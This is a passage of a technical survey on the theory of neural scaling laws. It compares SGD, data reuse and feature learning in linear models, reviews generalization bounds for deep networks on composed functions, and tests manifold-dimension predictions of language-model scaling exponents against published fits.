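The textbook bound is right about exact least squares, where a larger model soon does worse. Lavie and colleagues show the same rise in a polynomial fit. The test error peaks when there are as many parameters as examples and falls again beyond that, a pattern known as double descent. With the best choice of M, about 100 here, least squares has an excess risk of about 0.02, roughly the same as one pass of SGD with any larger M. Both excess risks then fall as n^(−1/2), but SGD does not require finding the right model size.

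In the formulas of Lin and colleagues, once M exceeds k, the ratio of variance to bias is γ, up to constants, for every n. This doesn't quite support their description of the variance as "of strict higher order", meaning that it becomes negligible beside the other terms as M and n grow. The variance has the same slope as the bias, so a fitted law absorbs it into the prefactor of the data term.

Whether it really becomes negligible depends on the target. Suppose that coordinate i contributes i^(−b) to the signal instead of i^(−a). A smaller b puts more of the signal in coordinates with low variance, which SGD learns late, so the target is harder. For b between 1 and a + 1, Lin and colleagues prove

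excess risk ≈ 1/M^(b−1) + 1/(γn)^((b−1)/a) + min(M, k)/n.

If b is less than a, the variance falls faster than the bias and becomes negligible. If b is greater than a, the variance can exceed the other terms, and a larger model may do slightly worse even after a single pass. A step size that shrinks as n^(a/b−1) prevents this.

### Repeated data

Further passes over the same data let SGD learn more coordinates but don't average out any more noise. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (Lin, Wu and Bartlett, 2025) extends the theorem to L updates on n examples. In the formula above, L replaces n in the bias and in k, but the variance is still divided by n. For a = 2, b = 1.5, n = 10,000, γ = 1 and a very large M, the formula gives the following values, again ignoring constants.

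| Passes | Coordinates learned | Bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 316 | 0.056 | 0.032 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A few passes over the data help, because repeated examples are nearly as good as new ones while the bias is larger than the variance. This holds for up to about n^(a/b−1) passes, which is 22 in this example. If the number of passes grows with n at that rate, the excess risk falls as n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/4) for a single pass. Simulations by Lin, Wu and Bartlett agree closely with both exponents. When b equals a, extra passes don't improve the exponent.

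The last row of the table is close to exact minimisation. The learner has fitted about as many coordinates as there are examples, and label noise keeps the variance from shrinking as n grows, so the loss of a large model does not decline. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, had earlier studied similar linear models trained to the lowest possible loss on noise-free labels. They argued that the loss then falls with exponent a − 1 in both the number of parameters and the number of examples. For a = 2 the data exponent is 1, twice that of one-pass SGD on the same spectrum.

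The limit on useful passes, n^(a/b−1), rises with the amount of data when b is less than a. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, derive similar limits for other linear problems. They also trained a language model with 0.3 billion parameters on datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, and recorded the number of passes, K, at which training on the repeated dataset only matched training on 0.75·K times as much fresh data. This number also rose with dataset size, roughly as its logarithm.

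### Features that change, and other optimisers

Lin and colleagues fix the features before training, whereas a neural network usually changes its features as it learns. In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) study a two-layer linear network that can change the strength of its initial features but cannot create new ones. With fixed features, the data exponent for one pass of SGD is β = (b − 1)/a. Feature learning raises this exponent to 2β/(1 + β) when β is below 1 and leaves it unchanged when β is above 1. For a = b = 2, the exponent rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

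The gain comes from features that grow stronger during training, which has the same effect as a rising learning rate. After t steps, the network has learned about t^(2/3) coordinates instead of t^(1/2). The exponent for model size doesn't change, because a network with M features can still represent only about M coordinates.

In *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) change the optimiser instead. SignSGD moves every weight by the same distance, using only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction. Gradient noise is weaker in low-variance coordinates, so the signs there are more reliable than the small gradients would suggest. The error in coordinate i then shrinks at a rate proportional to i^(−a/2) instead of SGD's i^(−a), so SignSGD learns the later coordinates sooner. The table gives the data exponents for large models.

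| Training method | a = 2, b = 2 | a = 2, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of SGD | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Best number of passes of SGD | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| One pass of SignSGD | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| One pass with feature learning, no label noise | 2/3 | 2/5 |

With noisy labels, the minimax exponent for these problems is (b − 1)/b, which is 1/2 in the first case and 1/3 in the second. Repetition and SignSGD reach this limit on the harder target. The feature-learning exponents are higher only because that model has noiseless labels, so they don't show that feature learning would exceed the limit on noisy data.

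The result for SignSGD also needs features that line up with the coordinates of the data. When Wang and colleagues rotated the features in simulations, SignSGD's advantage shrank. This may explain why Adam, which resembles SignSGD, seemed to have the same exponent as SGD in *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025), where the features are random mixtures. That paper proves that a form of momentum adjusted to the size of the model does improve the exponent.

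### From linear models to neural networks

These theorems describe some networks directly. Lavie and colleagues explain that under a standard scaling, the weights of an extremely wide network barely move during training, and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Practical networks are often far from this regime. Bordelon and colleagues' formula accurately predicted the slope for ordinary nonlinear networks trained on artificial functions on a circle and on an enlarged version of MNIST. On an enlarged CIFAR-10, the loss followed the prediction at first and then fell faster.

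The exponents measured for language models don't fit the formula of Lin and colleagues. If the parameter exponent is p = b − 1, the formula allows a data exponent of at most p/(1 + p), whatever the value of a. The refitted Chinchilla law has exponents of about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, while the theorem would allow at most 0.26 for data. Bordelon and colleagues' formula can match both exponents with a ≈ 1.54 and b = 1.35, but this doesn't test the theory, because two constants were chosen to match two exponents. Language models also use cross-entropy instead of squared loss, and Lin, Wu and Bartlett suggest studying logistic regression as a first step towards that case. Finally, the theorems assume the spectrum, so they don't explain why a dataset has a particular a or b.

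The explanation for the missing variance is better supported than the exponents. Lin and colleagues conjecture that fitted scaling laws look so simple because language models see their data only once or a few times. If so, repeating the data many times should create a penalty for model size, and stronger regularisation should reduce it. Kim, Kotha and colleagues found both effects in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). When they trained language models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the number of epochs tuned for each. With weight decay up to about 30 times the usual value, the loss fell steadily as model size increased, and the part of the loss above its floor fell as a power of model size with exponent 1.02.

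Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the penalty by training hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. Their simplest formula adds one term to the Chinchilla law,

P · (epochs after the first) · (parameters / unique tokens),

which is zero for a single pass. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the constant P by about 70%.

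This term resembles the textbook variance c(M)/n but doesn't grow as the linear theory implies. In that theory, the variance grows as the number of passes to the power 1/a, which is slower than linear, and stops depending on M once M exceeds k. In Lovelace and colleagues' more detailed fits, the penalty grows faster than linearly in both the number of repetitions and the ratio of parameters to tokens. The linear model therefore predicts the direction of the effects of repetition and regularisation in language models correctly, but not their rate.

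## Deep networks on composed functions: a bound far too high with nearly the right slope

In the linear model, the spectrum of the data and the difficulty of the target determine the exponent of the scaling law. Classical regression theory also covers nonlinear functions and derives an exponent from the target's smoothness and number of inputs. Schmidt-Hieber's minimax rate for sparse networks has an exponent of this kind.

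### Smoothness and dimension

Suppose each label is f(x) plus noise with variance 1, the d inputs lie between 0 and 1, and f has ν bounded derivatives. A simple learner can work as follows.

1. Divide the space of inputs into N equal cells. Each cell has sides of length N^(−1/d).
2. In each cell, approximate f by a polynomial of degree ν − 1. By Taylor's theorem, the error is at most a constant times the side length to the power ν, which is N^(−ν/d). The approximation error is the square of this, N^(−2ν/d).
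3. The polynomials have about N coefficients in total, and label noise adds about 1/n to the risk for each one. The estimation error is therefore about N/n.
4. More cells lower the approximation error but raise the estimation error. Up to a constant, the sum is smallest when the two are equal, at N = n^(d/(2ν+d)).

Substituting this N into either term gives

excess risk ≈ n^(−2ν/(2ν+d)).

*Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) describes the same balance for neural networks with N weights. The best N is always smaller than n, so the argument doesn't cover networks with more weights than examples.

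No method can guarantee a faster rate for every function with ν derivatives. Such a function can have a small bump in each cell, pointing up or down at random. The limit on the derivatives allows a height of about N^(−ν/d). Each cell contains about n/N examples, so averaging reduces the noise there to about √(N/n), which is as large as the bump when N has the value in step 4. No method can then reliably determine which way the bumps point, so the squared error is about the square of their height. Yang and Zhou (2023), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Over-parameterized Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, credit the minimax result to a 1982 paper by Stone.

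The bumps become smaller and more numerous as n grows, so the worst-case function again changes with the sample size. A fixed function may be much easier to learn. For example, a linear function of 15 inputs belongs to all of these classes, and least squares learns it with an excess risk of about 15/n.

For the worst functions with two derivatives, halving the error takes 3.4 times as much data when there are three inputs and 27 times as much when there are 15. The number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d, which is known as the curse of dimensionality. Smoothness helps a learner only if new inputs are close to training inputs, and in high dimensions they rarely are. A regular grid of 50,000 points has about 37 points along each axis in three dimensions, but only about two in 15 dimensions.

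Photographs and texts have far more than 15 inputs, yet networks learn from them. Favero (2025), in the thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, infers that learnable data must have hidden structure. One candidate is composition, which Schmidt-Hieber's theorem also assumes. Favero models it with simple grammars that build large features from smaller ones, and shows that the number of examples needed to learn such a grammar grows only polynomially with the dimension of the data.

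### A hard function made of two easier ones

*How DNNs Break the Curse of Dimensionality* (Jacot, Choi and Wen, 2024) also describes functions by their smoothness, and studies targets of the form h(g(x)), where g reduces many inputs to a few intermediate values and h computes the output from them. For instance, if a function depends only on how far x is from the origin, g can be the squared length of x. This g is very smooth, and h has a single input, so h is fairly easy to learn even if it is rough.

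When a learner's version of g is slightly wrong, h can magnify the mistake by at most its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function stretches the distance between two inputs. The error in the composed function is therefore at most a constant times the error in g, plus the error in h. With enough data, the part that is harder to learn sets the exponent:

exponent = the smaller of 2ν_g/(2ν_g + d_in) and 2ν_h/(2ν_h + d_mid),

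where d_in is the number of inputs, d_mid is the number of intermediate values, and ν_g and ν_h are the numbers of derivatives of g and h.

In the main experiment of Jacot and colleagues, g maps 15 inputs to three intermediate values and h maps these to 20 outputs. With ν_g = 8 and ν_h = 2, the exponents for g and h are 16/31 ≈ 0.52 and 4/7 ≈ 0.57, so the composed function has an exponent of about 1/2. A learner that ignores the composition has to fit a function of 15 inputs with only two derivatives, which gives an exponent of 4/19 ≈ 0.21. Going from 100 to 50,000 examples cuts the error 22-fold at an exponent of 1/2, but less than fourfold at 4/19.

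### The accordion network and its bound

The formula above describes the best that any learner could guarantee, and Jacot and colleagues wanted a bound for neural networks that comes close to it. They use an "accordion network", a chain of L shallow networks that each have one wide hidden layer and are joined by narrow connections. An ordinary deep network can be written in this form by factoring each of its middle weight matrices into a product of two.

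The complexity measure for a network with weights θ is

R(θ) = (ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρ_L) · [ (F₁/ρ₁)·√(d₀ + d₁) + … + (F_L/ρ_L)·√(d_(L−1) + d_L) ].

Here ρᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of the i-th shallow network, and d_(i−1) and dᵢ are its numbers of inputs and outputs. Fᵢ is a norm that does not penalise width. Each hidden unit contributes the length of its incoming weight vector, including its bias, times the length of its outgoing one, and the norm is the smallest sum of these products among networks of any width that compute the same function. Replacing each unit with two copies that each have half the outgoing weights doubles the width but leaves the sum unchanged. The norm is also at most half the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay reduces.

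If B limits the size of the outputs and b the length of the inputs, then with high probability every network satisfies approximately

√(population risk) − √(training loss) ≤ 14.6 · √( B·b·R(θ)/√n ) + a smaller term.

When the training loss is close to zero, squaring both sides gives a population risk of at most about 213·B·b·R(θ)/√n.

The proof resembles that of the spectral-norm bound, but it uses each shallow network's Lipschitz constant, rather than the product of the spectral norms of its two weight matrices, to bound how much the network can stretch a change in its input. For example, a function of one input that zigzags with slope 1 has a Lipschitz constant of 1 however many teeth it has, while the product of the spectral norms grows with the number of teeth. The new bound still multiplies the Lipschitz constants of successive shallow networks, so it can be too high for the same reason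 as the spectral-norm bound.

To obtain a rate, Jacot and colleagues work out how large R(θ) must be for the network to approximate g and h. The exponent they prove is the smallest of

1/2, 2ν_g/(2ν_g + d_in + 3) and 2ν_h/(2ν_h + d_mid + 3).

The 3 comes from known results on how well shallow networks with a limited norm approximate smooth functions. The 1/2 appears because the bound falls as 1/√n even when R(θ) doesn't need to grow.

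Lipschitz constants are hard to compute, so Jacot and colleagues also analyse a version of R(θ) that uses spectral norms instead. The resulting bound can have a much worse rate when several parts are hard to learn. For example, if a target has ten parts, and for each of them the number of inputs plus 3 is three times the number of derivatives, the exponent is 0.40 with Lipschitz constants and 0.14 with spectral norms.

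### The measured slopes

Jacot and colleagues drew g and h at random from Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions with adjustable smoothness. They varied ν_g and ν_h between 0.5 and 10 and trained on nine sample sizes from 100 to 50,000. For each pair of values, they compared a kernel method (a linear model with fixed features), a shallow network with 50,000 hidden units, an ordinary 12-layer network and an accordion network. They estimated the slope by fitting a straight line to test error against sample size on log-log axes.

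The formula that best matched the measured slopes keeps the limit of 1/2 from the proved rate but drops the 3, so it differs from both the proved rate and the ideal one. The table gives the exponents for three of the settings.

| Formula | ν_g = 8, ν_h = 2 | ν_g = 9, ν_h = 10 | ν_g = 2, ν_h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the composition | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Harder part, ideal rate | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
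| Proved for accordion networks | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Best match to the experiments | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Composition helps only in the first column, because in the second the whole function is already smooth and in the third g is too hard to learn. The measured slopes followed this pattern, changing from one regime to another depending on whether g or h was harder to learn. The accordion network improved most on the shallow one when g was smooth and h was rough.

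This is good evidence that deep networks can exploit composition and that the formula predicts when they will. It is weaker evidence for a precise exponent. Jacot and colleagues chose the combined formula after seeing the slopes, and they write that the measurements are too noisy to settle what the rates should be. Over a 500-fold range of data, exponents of 0.40 and 0.50 predict 12-fold and 22-fold falls in error, a difference of less than a factor of two.

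The choice of targets also favours a minimax formula. A random draw from one of these Gaussian processes is about equally rough everywhere and at every scale, much like the function with a bump in every cell, so it is typically nearly as hard to learn as the worst one. Natural data may be rough in some places and smooth in others.

### A factor of ten million

Jacot and colleagues also computed the bound itself for the trained networks, and it was roughly 10⁷ times the test error. A bound that loose is higher than the error from always predicting the average label, unless the test error is below a ten-millionth of the label variance. The constant of 213 accounts for only a small part of the excess, so most of it presumably comes from R(θ).

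If the error falls as n^(−a), a bound that falls at the same rate but starts K times too high needs

K^(1/a) times as much data

to reach the same value. For K = 10⁷ and a = 1/2, this is a factor of 10¹⁴. The bound would fall to the error measured at 50,000 examples only after 5 × 10¹⁸ examples. At the slower exponent of 4/19, the factor would be about 10³³. Someone who used the bound to decide how much data to collect would be wrong by these factors. But the slope would still be useful to someone who had measured the error at one sample size, because it implies that four times the data will halve it.

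The match between the slopes of the bound and the test error is less impressive than it looks. The formula that best fits the experiments gives an exponent of 1/2 in both synthetic tasks in the main comparison, and any bound proportional to R(θ)/√n has that slope when R(θ) stays constant, whatever the target. The result does show that R(θ) grew little as data were added, whereas the norms in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments grew fast enough to make the spectral bound rise.

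The third column of the table, where the error should fall much more slowly than 1/√n, is a harder test. As data were added, the version of the bound with Lipschitz constants fell, while the version with spectral norms and all the earlier bounds in the comparison rose. The fall is in the direction the theory predicts, but it was slow and noisy, and Jacot and colleagues warn against firm conclusions. They estimated the Lipschitz constants from 100 random points, which can only underestimate the true constants, so the plotted values are not guaranteed upper limits.

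The bound also depends on how long training continues. The random starting weights add a lot to the norms, and weight decay removes this excess slowly, often after the training and test losses have settled. Jacot and colleagues therefore recommend training until the norms converge. Without this extra training, two networks with the same test error could have very different bounds.

### Is 1/2 a real limit?

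Jacot and colleagues suspect that the 3 is an artefact of the proof but that the limit of 1/2 may be real. They cite Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss*, for the claim that norm-based measures cannot yield faster rates. That paper's result is narrower. For a smooth loss such as squared error, and a class with Rademacher complexity √(C/n), it proves that, up to constants and logarithms,

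excess risk ≤ C/n + √(L*·C/n),

where L* is the lowest population risk in the class. Srebro and colleagues show that the slower second term is unavoidable in general when L* is positive. If L* is zero, the second term vanishes and the bound falls as 1/n. The labels of Jacot and colleagues contain no noise, so L* is zero whenever some network in the class reproduces the target exactly.

The absence of noise also weakens the case for treating the ideal rate as a limit on how fast error can fall. The estimation error of N/n came from averaging noisy labels. Without noise, the learner can use almost as many cells as examples, and its error falls roughly as n^(−2ν/d). For a function of 15 inputs with eight derivatives, such as g, the exponent would be 16/15 instead of 16/31. Jacot and colleagues support their ideal rate with what they call a naive argument, that learning the composed function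 should be at least as hard as learning its hardest part. For noise-free labels, this argument doesn't rule out a slope twice as steep as the ones they measured.

Even with noisy labels, norm-based bounds can beat 1/2. Yang and Zhou study shallow ReLU networks that minimise training loss under a limit on a norm much like Fᵢ. Their own earlier proof had given n^(−2ν/(2ν+d+3)) for smooth targets and n^(−1/2) for targets that a network with a bounded norm can represent, possibly with infinitely many units. These rates have the same 3 and the same 1/2 as the theorem for accordion networks. The new proof measures the richness of only those networks that make similar predictions on the training inputs, instead of the whole class. The two rates improve to

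n^(−2ν/(2ν+d)) and n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)),

apart from a logarithmic factor, and both are minimax. The second exponent is 0.67 for three inputs and 0.55 for 15, and approaches 1/2 only as the number of inputs grows. Yang and Zhou also prove the same rates for training with a suitable amount of weight decay, provided that it finds the global minimum.

For shallow networks, both the 3 and the limit of 1/2 came from the method of proof. Huang and colleagues describe the extension to deep networks as largely open. If the measured slopes do level off at 1/2, imperfect training could be the reason.

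### Exact training at infinite width

Jacot and colleagues' rate applies to an infinitely wide accordion network that globally minimises its training loss plus a multiple of R(θ). They note that finding such a minimum is NP-hard even for shallow networks with a norm penalty, although a network whose penalised loss is within a constant factor of the minimum would be enough. They assume infinite width because they couldn't prove that a finite network can approximate an infinite one without a larger norm or Lipschitz constant.

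The experiments instead used Adam with ordinary weight decay to train accordion networks with hidden layers of 900 units. Weight decay limits the norms but doesn't directly control the Lipschitz constants. Jacot and colleagues suggest that large learning rates keep these constants small, because training is unstable when a small change to the weights has a large effect. This is plausible but unproved, so the theorem doesn't explain the measured slopes, even where it predicts them well. Failure to reach the global minimum doesn't seem to have made the slopes shallower. A constant shortfall in training would have flattened the curves, but the measured slopes are mostly at least as steep as the proved ones.

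Huang and colleagues remove the assumption of infinite width. Their theorem covers composed functions and ordinary deep ReLU networks of any width above a threshold. It assumes a limit on the product of the layers' norms, where each norm is the square root of the sum of squared weights and biases plus 1. The rate again depends on the number of inputs to each part rather than to the whole function, but it is much slower. With 15 inputs, three intermediate values, ν_g = 8 and ν_h = 2, the proved exponent is about 0.04. Halving the guaranteed error would take about 100 million times as much data, compared with four times at an exponent of 1/2. They don't know whether their rates are optimal for this kind of constraint, and their theorem still assumes that training finds the lowest loss allowed by the norm limit.

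Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, takes a different direction and replaces smoothness with circuit size. Suppose that approximating a function to within ε takes a logic circuit with about ε^(−γ) gates. There are at most (3T²)^T circuits with T gates, so the argument for finite classes gives an estimation error of about T/n, apart from a logarithm. Balancing this against an approximation error of ε² gives a rate of

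n^(−2/(2+γ)).

A function of d inputs with ν derivatives needs at most about ε^(−d/ν) gates, and setting γ = d/ν gives the classical rate. But a function with many inputs and few derivatives may still have a small circuit. For example, the circuit for a composed function only has to compute one part after another, so the function's γ is the largest d/ν among the parts.

Jacot relates the size of these circuits to a norm on the weights of residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input. In the worst case, converting a circuit into such a network and back can square the number of gates. The increase is smaller for composed smooth functions, where γ rises only from d/ν to (d+3)/ν. Jacot therefore calls the 2024 rates almost tight, but concedes that such bounds are very loose in practice and that the reason is unclear.

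## Predicting language-model scaling exponents from properties of the data

Jacot and colleagues could calculate an exponent for each target because they had chosen its smoothness and its number of inputs. For text and photographs, researchers had to measure the exponents and then look for an explanation. Most earlier theory predicted that error falls as a power of the number of training examples, with an exponent of 1/2 or 1. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured exponents that mostly lay between 0.07 and 0.35.

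| Task | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Slower rate from theory | 0.5 | 4 times |
| ImageNet classification | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 10 times |
| German–English translation | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.0936 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.0656 | 39,000 times |

Part of the mismatch arises because the theoretical exponents mostly describe a fixed class of models, whereas Hestness and colleagues searched for the best model size for each amount of data. When they fixed the size of a translation model and allowed for a constant minimum error, the exponents were 0.30 and 0.36 instead of 0.128. The exponent also depends on how error is measured. For the same ImageNet task, it was 0.49 when they counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses.

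The architecture and optimiser mattered much less. Two quite different recurrent networks had almost the same exponent for predicting words, and replacing SGD with Adam lowered the error in predicting characters by about 5% with little effect on the exponent. This suggests that the exponent depends mainly on the data. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey, still lists this pattern as a puzzle that current theory only partly explains.

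### Dividing up a manifold

In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed that the data's intrinsic dimension, d, sets the exponent for model size. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally. For example, photographs of a chair on a turntable may have thousands of pixels, but a single angle is enough to identify each one, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. Such data lie on a manifold, a smooth and usually curved surface inside the much larger space of possible inputs.

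They apply the cell-by-cell argument behind the classical rate to the manifold instead of the whole input space. A ReLU network with N parameters can divide the manifold into about N regions and is roughly linear in each, so the squared error is proportional to N^(−4/d). The cross-entropy above its minimum scales with the same exponent, because small errors in the predicted probabilities raise the cross-entropy in proportion to their squares.

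Sharma and Kaplan stress that 4/d is a lower limit on the exponent, since a network may learn an unusually simple function faster. They trained "student" networks of various sizes to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs, and the exponents came close to 4/d. When the teacher was a sum of two functions, one of three inputs and the other of six different inputs, the total dimension was about nine but the exponent matched 4/d with d = 6, evidently because the students had learned the two functions separately.

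One way to estimate d for real data uses the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. The number of points within distance r of a given point grows as r^d, so a fraction μ^(−d) of points have a second neighbour more than μ times as far away as the first. On a two-dimensional surface, the second neighbour is at least 10% further away than the first for 83% of points. That share falls to 24% in 15 dimensions and about 0.02% in 90. High dimensions are hard to measure because all the neighbours are almost equally far away. In tests on artificial data, Sharma and Kaplan found that the method was fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions, but that its estimates were usually too low beyond that.

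The theory did poorly for language models. The loss of GPT-type models falls with exponent 0.076 in the number of parameters, which corresponds to a dimension of 4/0.076 ≈ 53. Sharma and Kaplan took the final activations of a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on the last token of 10,000 texts and estimated a dimension above 90. The observed exponent is compatible with the lower limit this estimate implies, but the estimate does not predict the exponent accurately. When they used the 1,024 tokens of a single passage instead, the estimate was about 7, and they concluded that one number may not describe the geometry of text.

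### A theorem for transformers

Havrilla and Liao (2024) replaced this informal argument with a proof in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, use attention heads to combine information from different tokens.

The theorem assumes that the inputs have D coordinates but lie on a d-dimensional manifold, and that each label is f(x) without noise. The function f has smoothness β, with β at most 1. This means that its values at two points differ by at most a constant times their distance to the power β. For the exact ERM over a suitable class of transformers, the expected squared error is at most

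(constants and logarithms) · D · d² · n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

The number of input coordinates affects only the prefactor. A second theorem limits the approximation error of a network with N parameters to about N^(−2β/d). If the error really falls at these rates, the scaling exponents for data and model size are

α_D = 2β/(2β + d) and α_N = 2β/d.

For β = 1 these become 2/(2 + d) and 2/d. Sharma and Kaplan's 4/d corresponds to β = 2, which the theorem doesn't cover.

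Havrilla and Liao tested the data exponent by training 125-million-parameter language models on three datasets: OpenWebText (web pages), a collection of SQL code, and TinyStories (short stories written by language models). The training sets spanned three orders of magnitude in size. To estimate d, they took 32 final-layer activations from each document and measured the distances from each activation to its 20 nearest neighbours.

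The measured exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15, and the predictions were within 0.02 of them. TinyStories had the lowest estimated dimension and the steepest curve, as the theory implies.

The results for model size were worse. Havrilla and Liao report that their predictions for the GPT-2 and Pythia families were too low. For GPT-2, however, their published estimate of 15.56 dimensions for OpenWebText gives an exponent of 0.13, well above the measured 0.076. They suggest that the largest models may not have been trained long enough, and that the unavoidable randomness of text may distort the slope.

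*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) extends the theorem to networks that use only a few of their component networks, or "experts", for each token. The exponents stay the same if N counts only the parameters in use, and the choice of experts adds a separate term that shrinks as 1/n. Zoubeirou a Mayaki describes the result as a conservative statistical baseline, not a tight prediction of what training does.

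### How much depends on the estimated dimension

The measured exponents span only 0.05, so an accuracy of 0.02 is little better than guessing 0.125 for every dataset, which would have missed by at most 0.025. The formula is also insensitive to the dimension d in this range, since any d from about 11 to 18 gives an exponent between 0.10 and 0.15. Three datasets are too few to show that the small differences between their exponents depend on d.

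The estimate of d varies by more than this, depending on which activations one measures:

| Activations measured | Estimated d | 2/(2 + d) |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, GPT-2 (Sharma and Kaplan) | 7 | 0.22 |
| Positions near the 1,024th token (Havrilla and Liao) | 12.9 | 0.13 |
| OpenWebText, 768 numbers per activation (Havrilla and Liao) | 15.6 | 0.11 |
| OpenWebText, 1,536 numbers per activation (Havrilla and Liao) | 18.7 | 0.10 |
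| The Pile, largest Pythia model (Havrilla and Liao) | 20.0 | 0.09 |
| Last tokens of 10,000 texts, GPT-2 (Sharma and Kaplan) | over 90 | under 0.022 |

Havrilla and Liao call their estimates fairly stable, and *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) obtained a similar range of 15 to 22 for models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. But within Havrilla and Liao's estimates, the choice of model or position changes the predicted exponent by 0.02 or more, as much as the error they report. Sharma and Kaplan found that using more neighbours lowers the estimate.

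All these estimates measure the dimension of a trained network's activations, not of the text itself. Training determines which features of the text the activations keep, so their dimension is partly a result of the learning that the theory is supposed to explain. This means nobody can use these estimates to calculate the exponent from the text before training a network. The prediction isn't circular, though, because measurements from one trained model can still be used to predict how the loss of other models will change with the amount of data.

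The predictions also depend on the smoothness β, which Havrilla and Liao set to 1 without measuring it. They say that a better estimate would probably improve the predictions. The formula for α_D depends only on the ratio d/β, so 15 dimensions with β = 1 and 30 dimensions with β = 2 give the same exponent. A match between the predicted and measured exponents therefore can't confirm the dimension separately from the assumed smoothness.

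The networks in the theorem also differ greatly from those in the experiment. The number of attention heads the theorem permits grows as d·n^(d/(2β+d)). For 15 dimensions and a billion examples, that is over a billion heads, ignoring constant factors. The tested models had 12 heads in each layer, whatever the size of the training set, and nobody checked that they were exact empirical risk minimisers (ERMs).

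### The part of the loss that stays

The theorem bounds a squared error that can fall to zero, but part of a language model's loss is unavoidable. Havrilla and Liao give a partial argument for extending the rate to classification and leave cross-entropy to future work. Sharma and Kaplan's argument about small errors helps here, but it applies only to the excess over the lowest possible loss.

Havrilla and Liao fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the whole loss. If the excess falls as n^(−a), the slope of that line at any point is

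a · (excess loss / whole loss).

When half of the loss is unavoidable, for example, an exponent of 0.25 for the excess loss looks like 0.125 for the total loss. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law has a separate constant for the unavoidable loss, so its exponents are closer to what the theorem describes. The data exponent is 0.28 in the original fit and 0.37 in the refit. A dimension of 16 gives an exponent of only 0.11, and matching the two fits would take dimensions of about 5 and 3, respectively.

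These higher exponents are compatible with an upper bound, but Havrilla and Liao's own measurements are harder to reconcile with one. Their predicted exponents were generally slightly too high, so the measured loss fell more slowly than the bound guarantees. The unavoidable loss and the fixed model size are likely reasons. If so, the close agreement comes partly from comparing the exponent of one quantity with the slope of another.

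Hestness and colleagues' data allow another check. In the theory, the model size that gives the lowest bound grows as n^(1−α_D). With α_D = 0.0656, the exponent for words, model size should grow as n^0.93, but the size of the best models grew only as about n^0.69 to n^0.78. An α_D between about 0.2 and 0.3 would match this growth, and is a plausible value for the excess loss alone. The comparison is rough because those networks were not transformers and may not have been fully trained.

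### Predicting one exponent from the other

The two formulas can be combined to eliminate both d and β:

α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N).

Havrilla and Liao applied this to published scaling laws. The first row of the table uses 2020 fits for GPT-type models, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also quotes, and the last row adds the refitted Chinchilla law.

| Scaling law | Measured α_N | Implied α_D | Measured α_D |
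|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-type models | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, refitted | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The original Chinchilla fit comes closest. In the other direction, its data exponent of 0.28 implies a model-size exponent of 0.39, compared with the measured 0.34. Havrilla and Liao's table lists 0.33, which is closer to the measured value but doesn't follow from the formula.

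The other two rows are a problem for the theory. The formula makes α_D smaller than α_N for any choice of dimension and smoothness, but both fits have α_D larger. Sharma and Kaplan had already noticed that α_D was slightly larger than α_N in almost all published measurements, contrary to classical expectations.

Bahri and colleagues' version fits this pattern better. The distance from a new point to the nearest of n training points shrinks as n^(−1/d), just as the size of a region shrinks with the number of parameters. If the labels contain no noise and the network fits them all, the loss should therefore scale with the same exponent in data as in parameters. They prove an upper bound on the loss with exponent 1/d and argue, without a general proof, that the typical exponent is about 4/d. The 4/d estimate matched results for artificial teachers, but the match was less clear for standard image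 datasets. They also found that adding noise to the images changed the exponent while merging classes did not, which supports the idea that the geometry of the inputs matters.

The exponents also give conflicting dimensions. If α_N = 2/d, the GPT-type fit implies about 26 dimensions and the original Chinchilla fit about 6. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) attributes the difference to large models in the earlier study being trained on too little data. That may well be right, but then the exponent reflects how people trained the models as well as the geometry of text.

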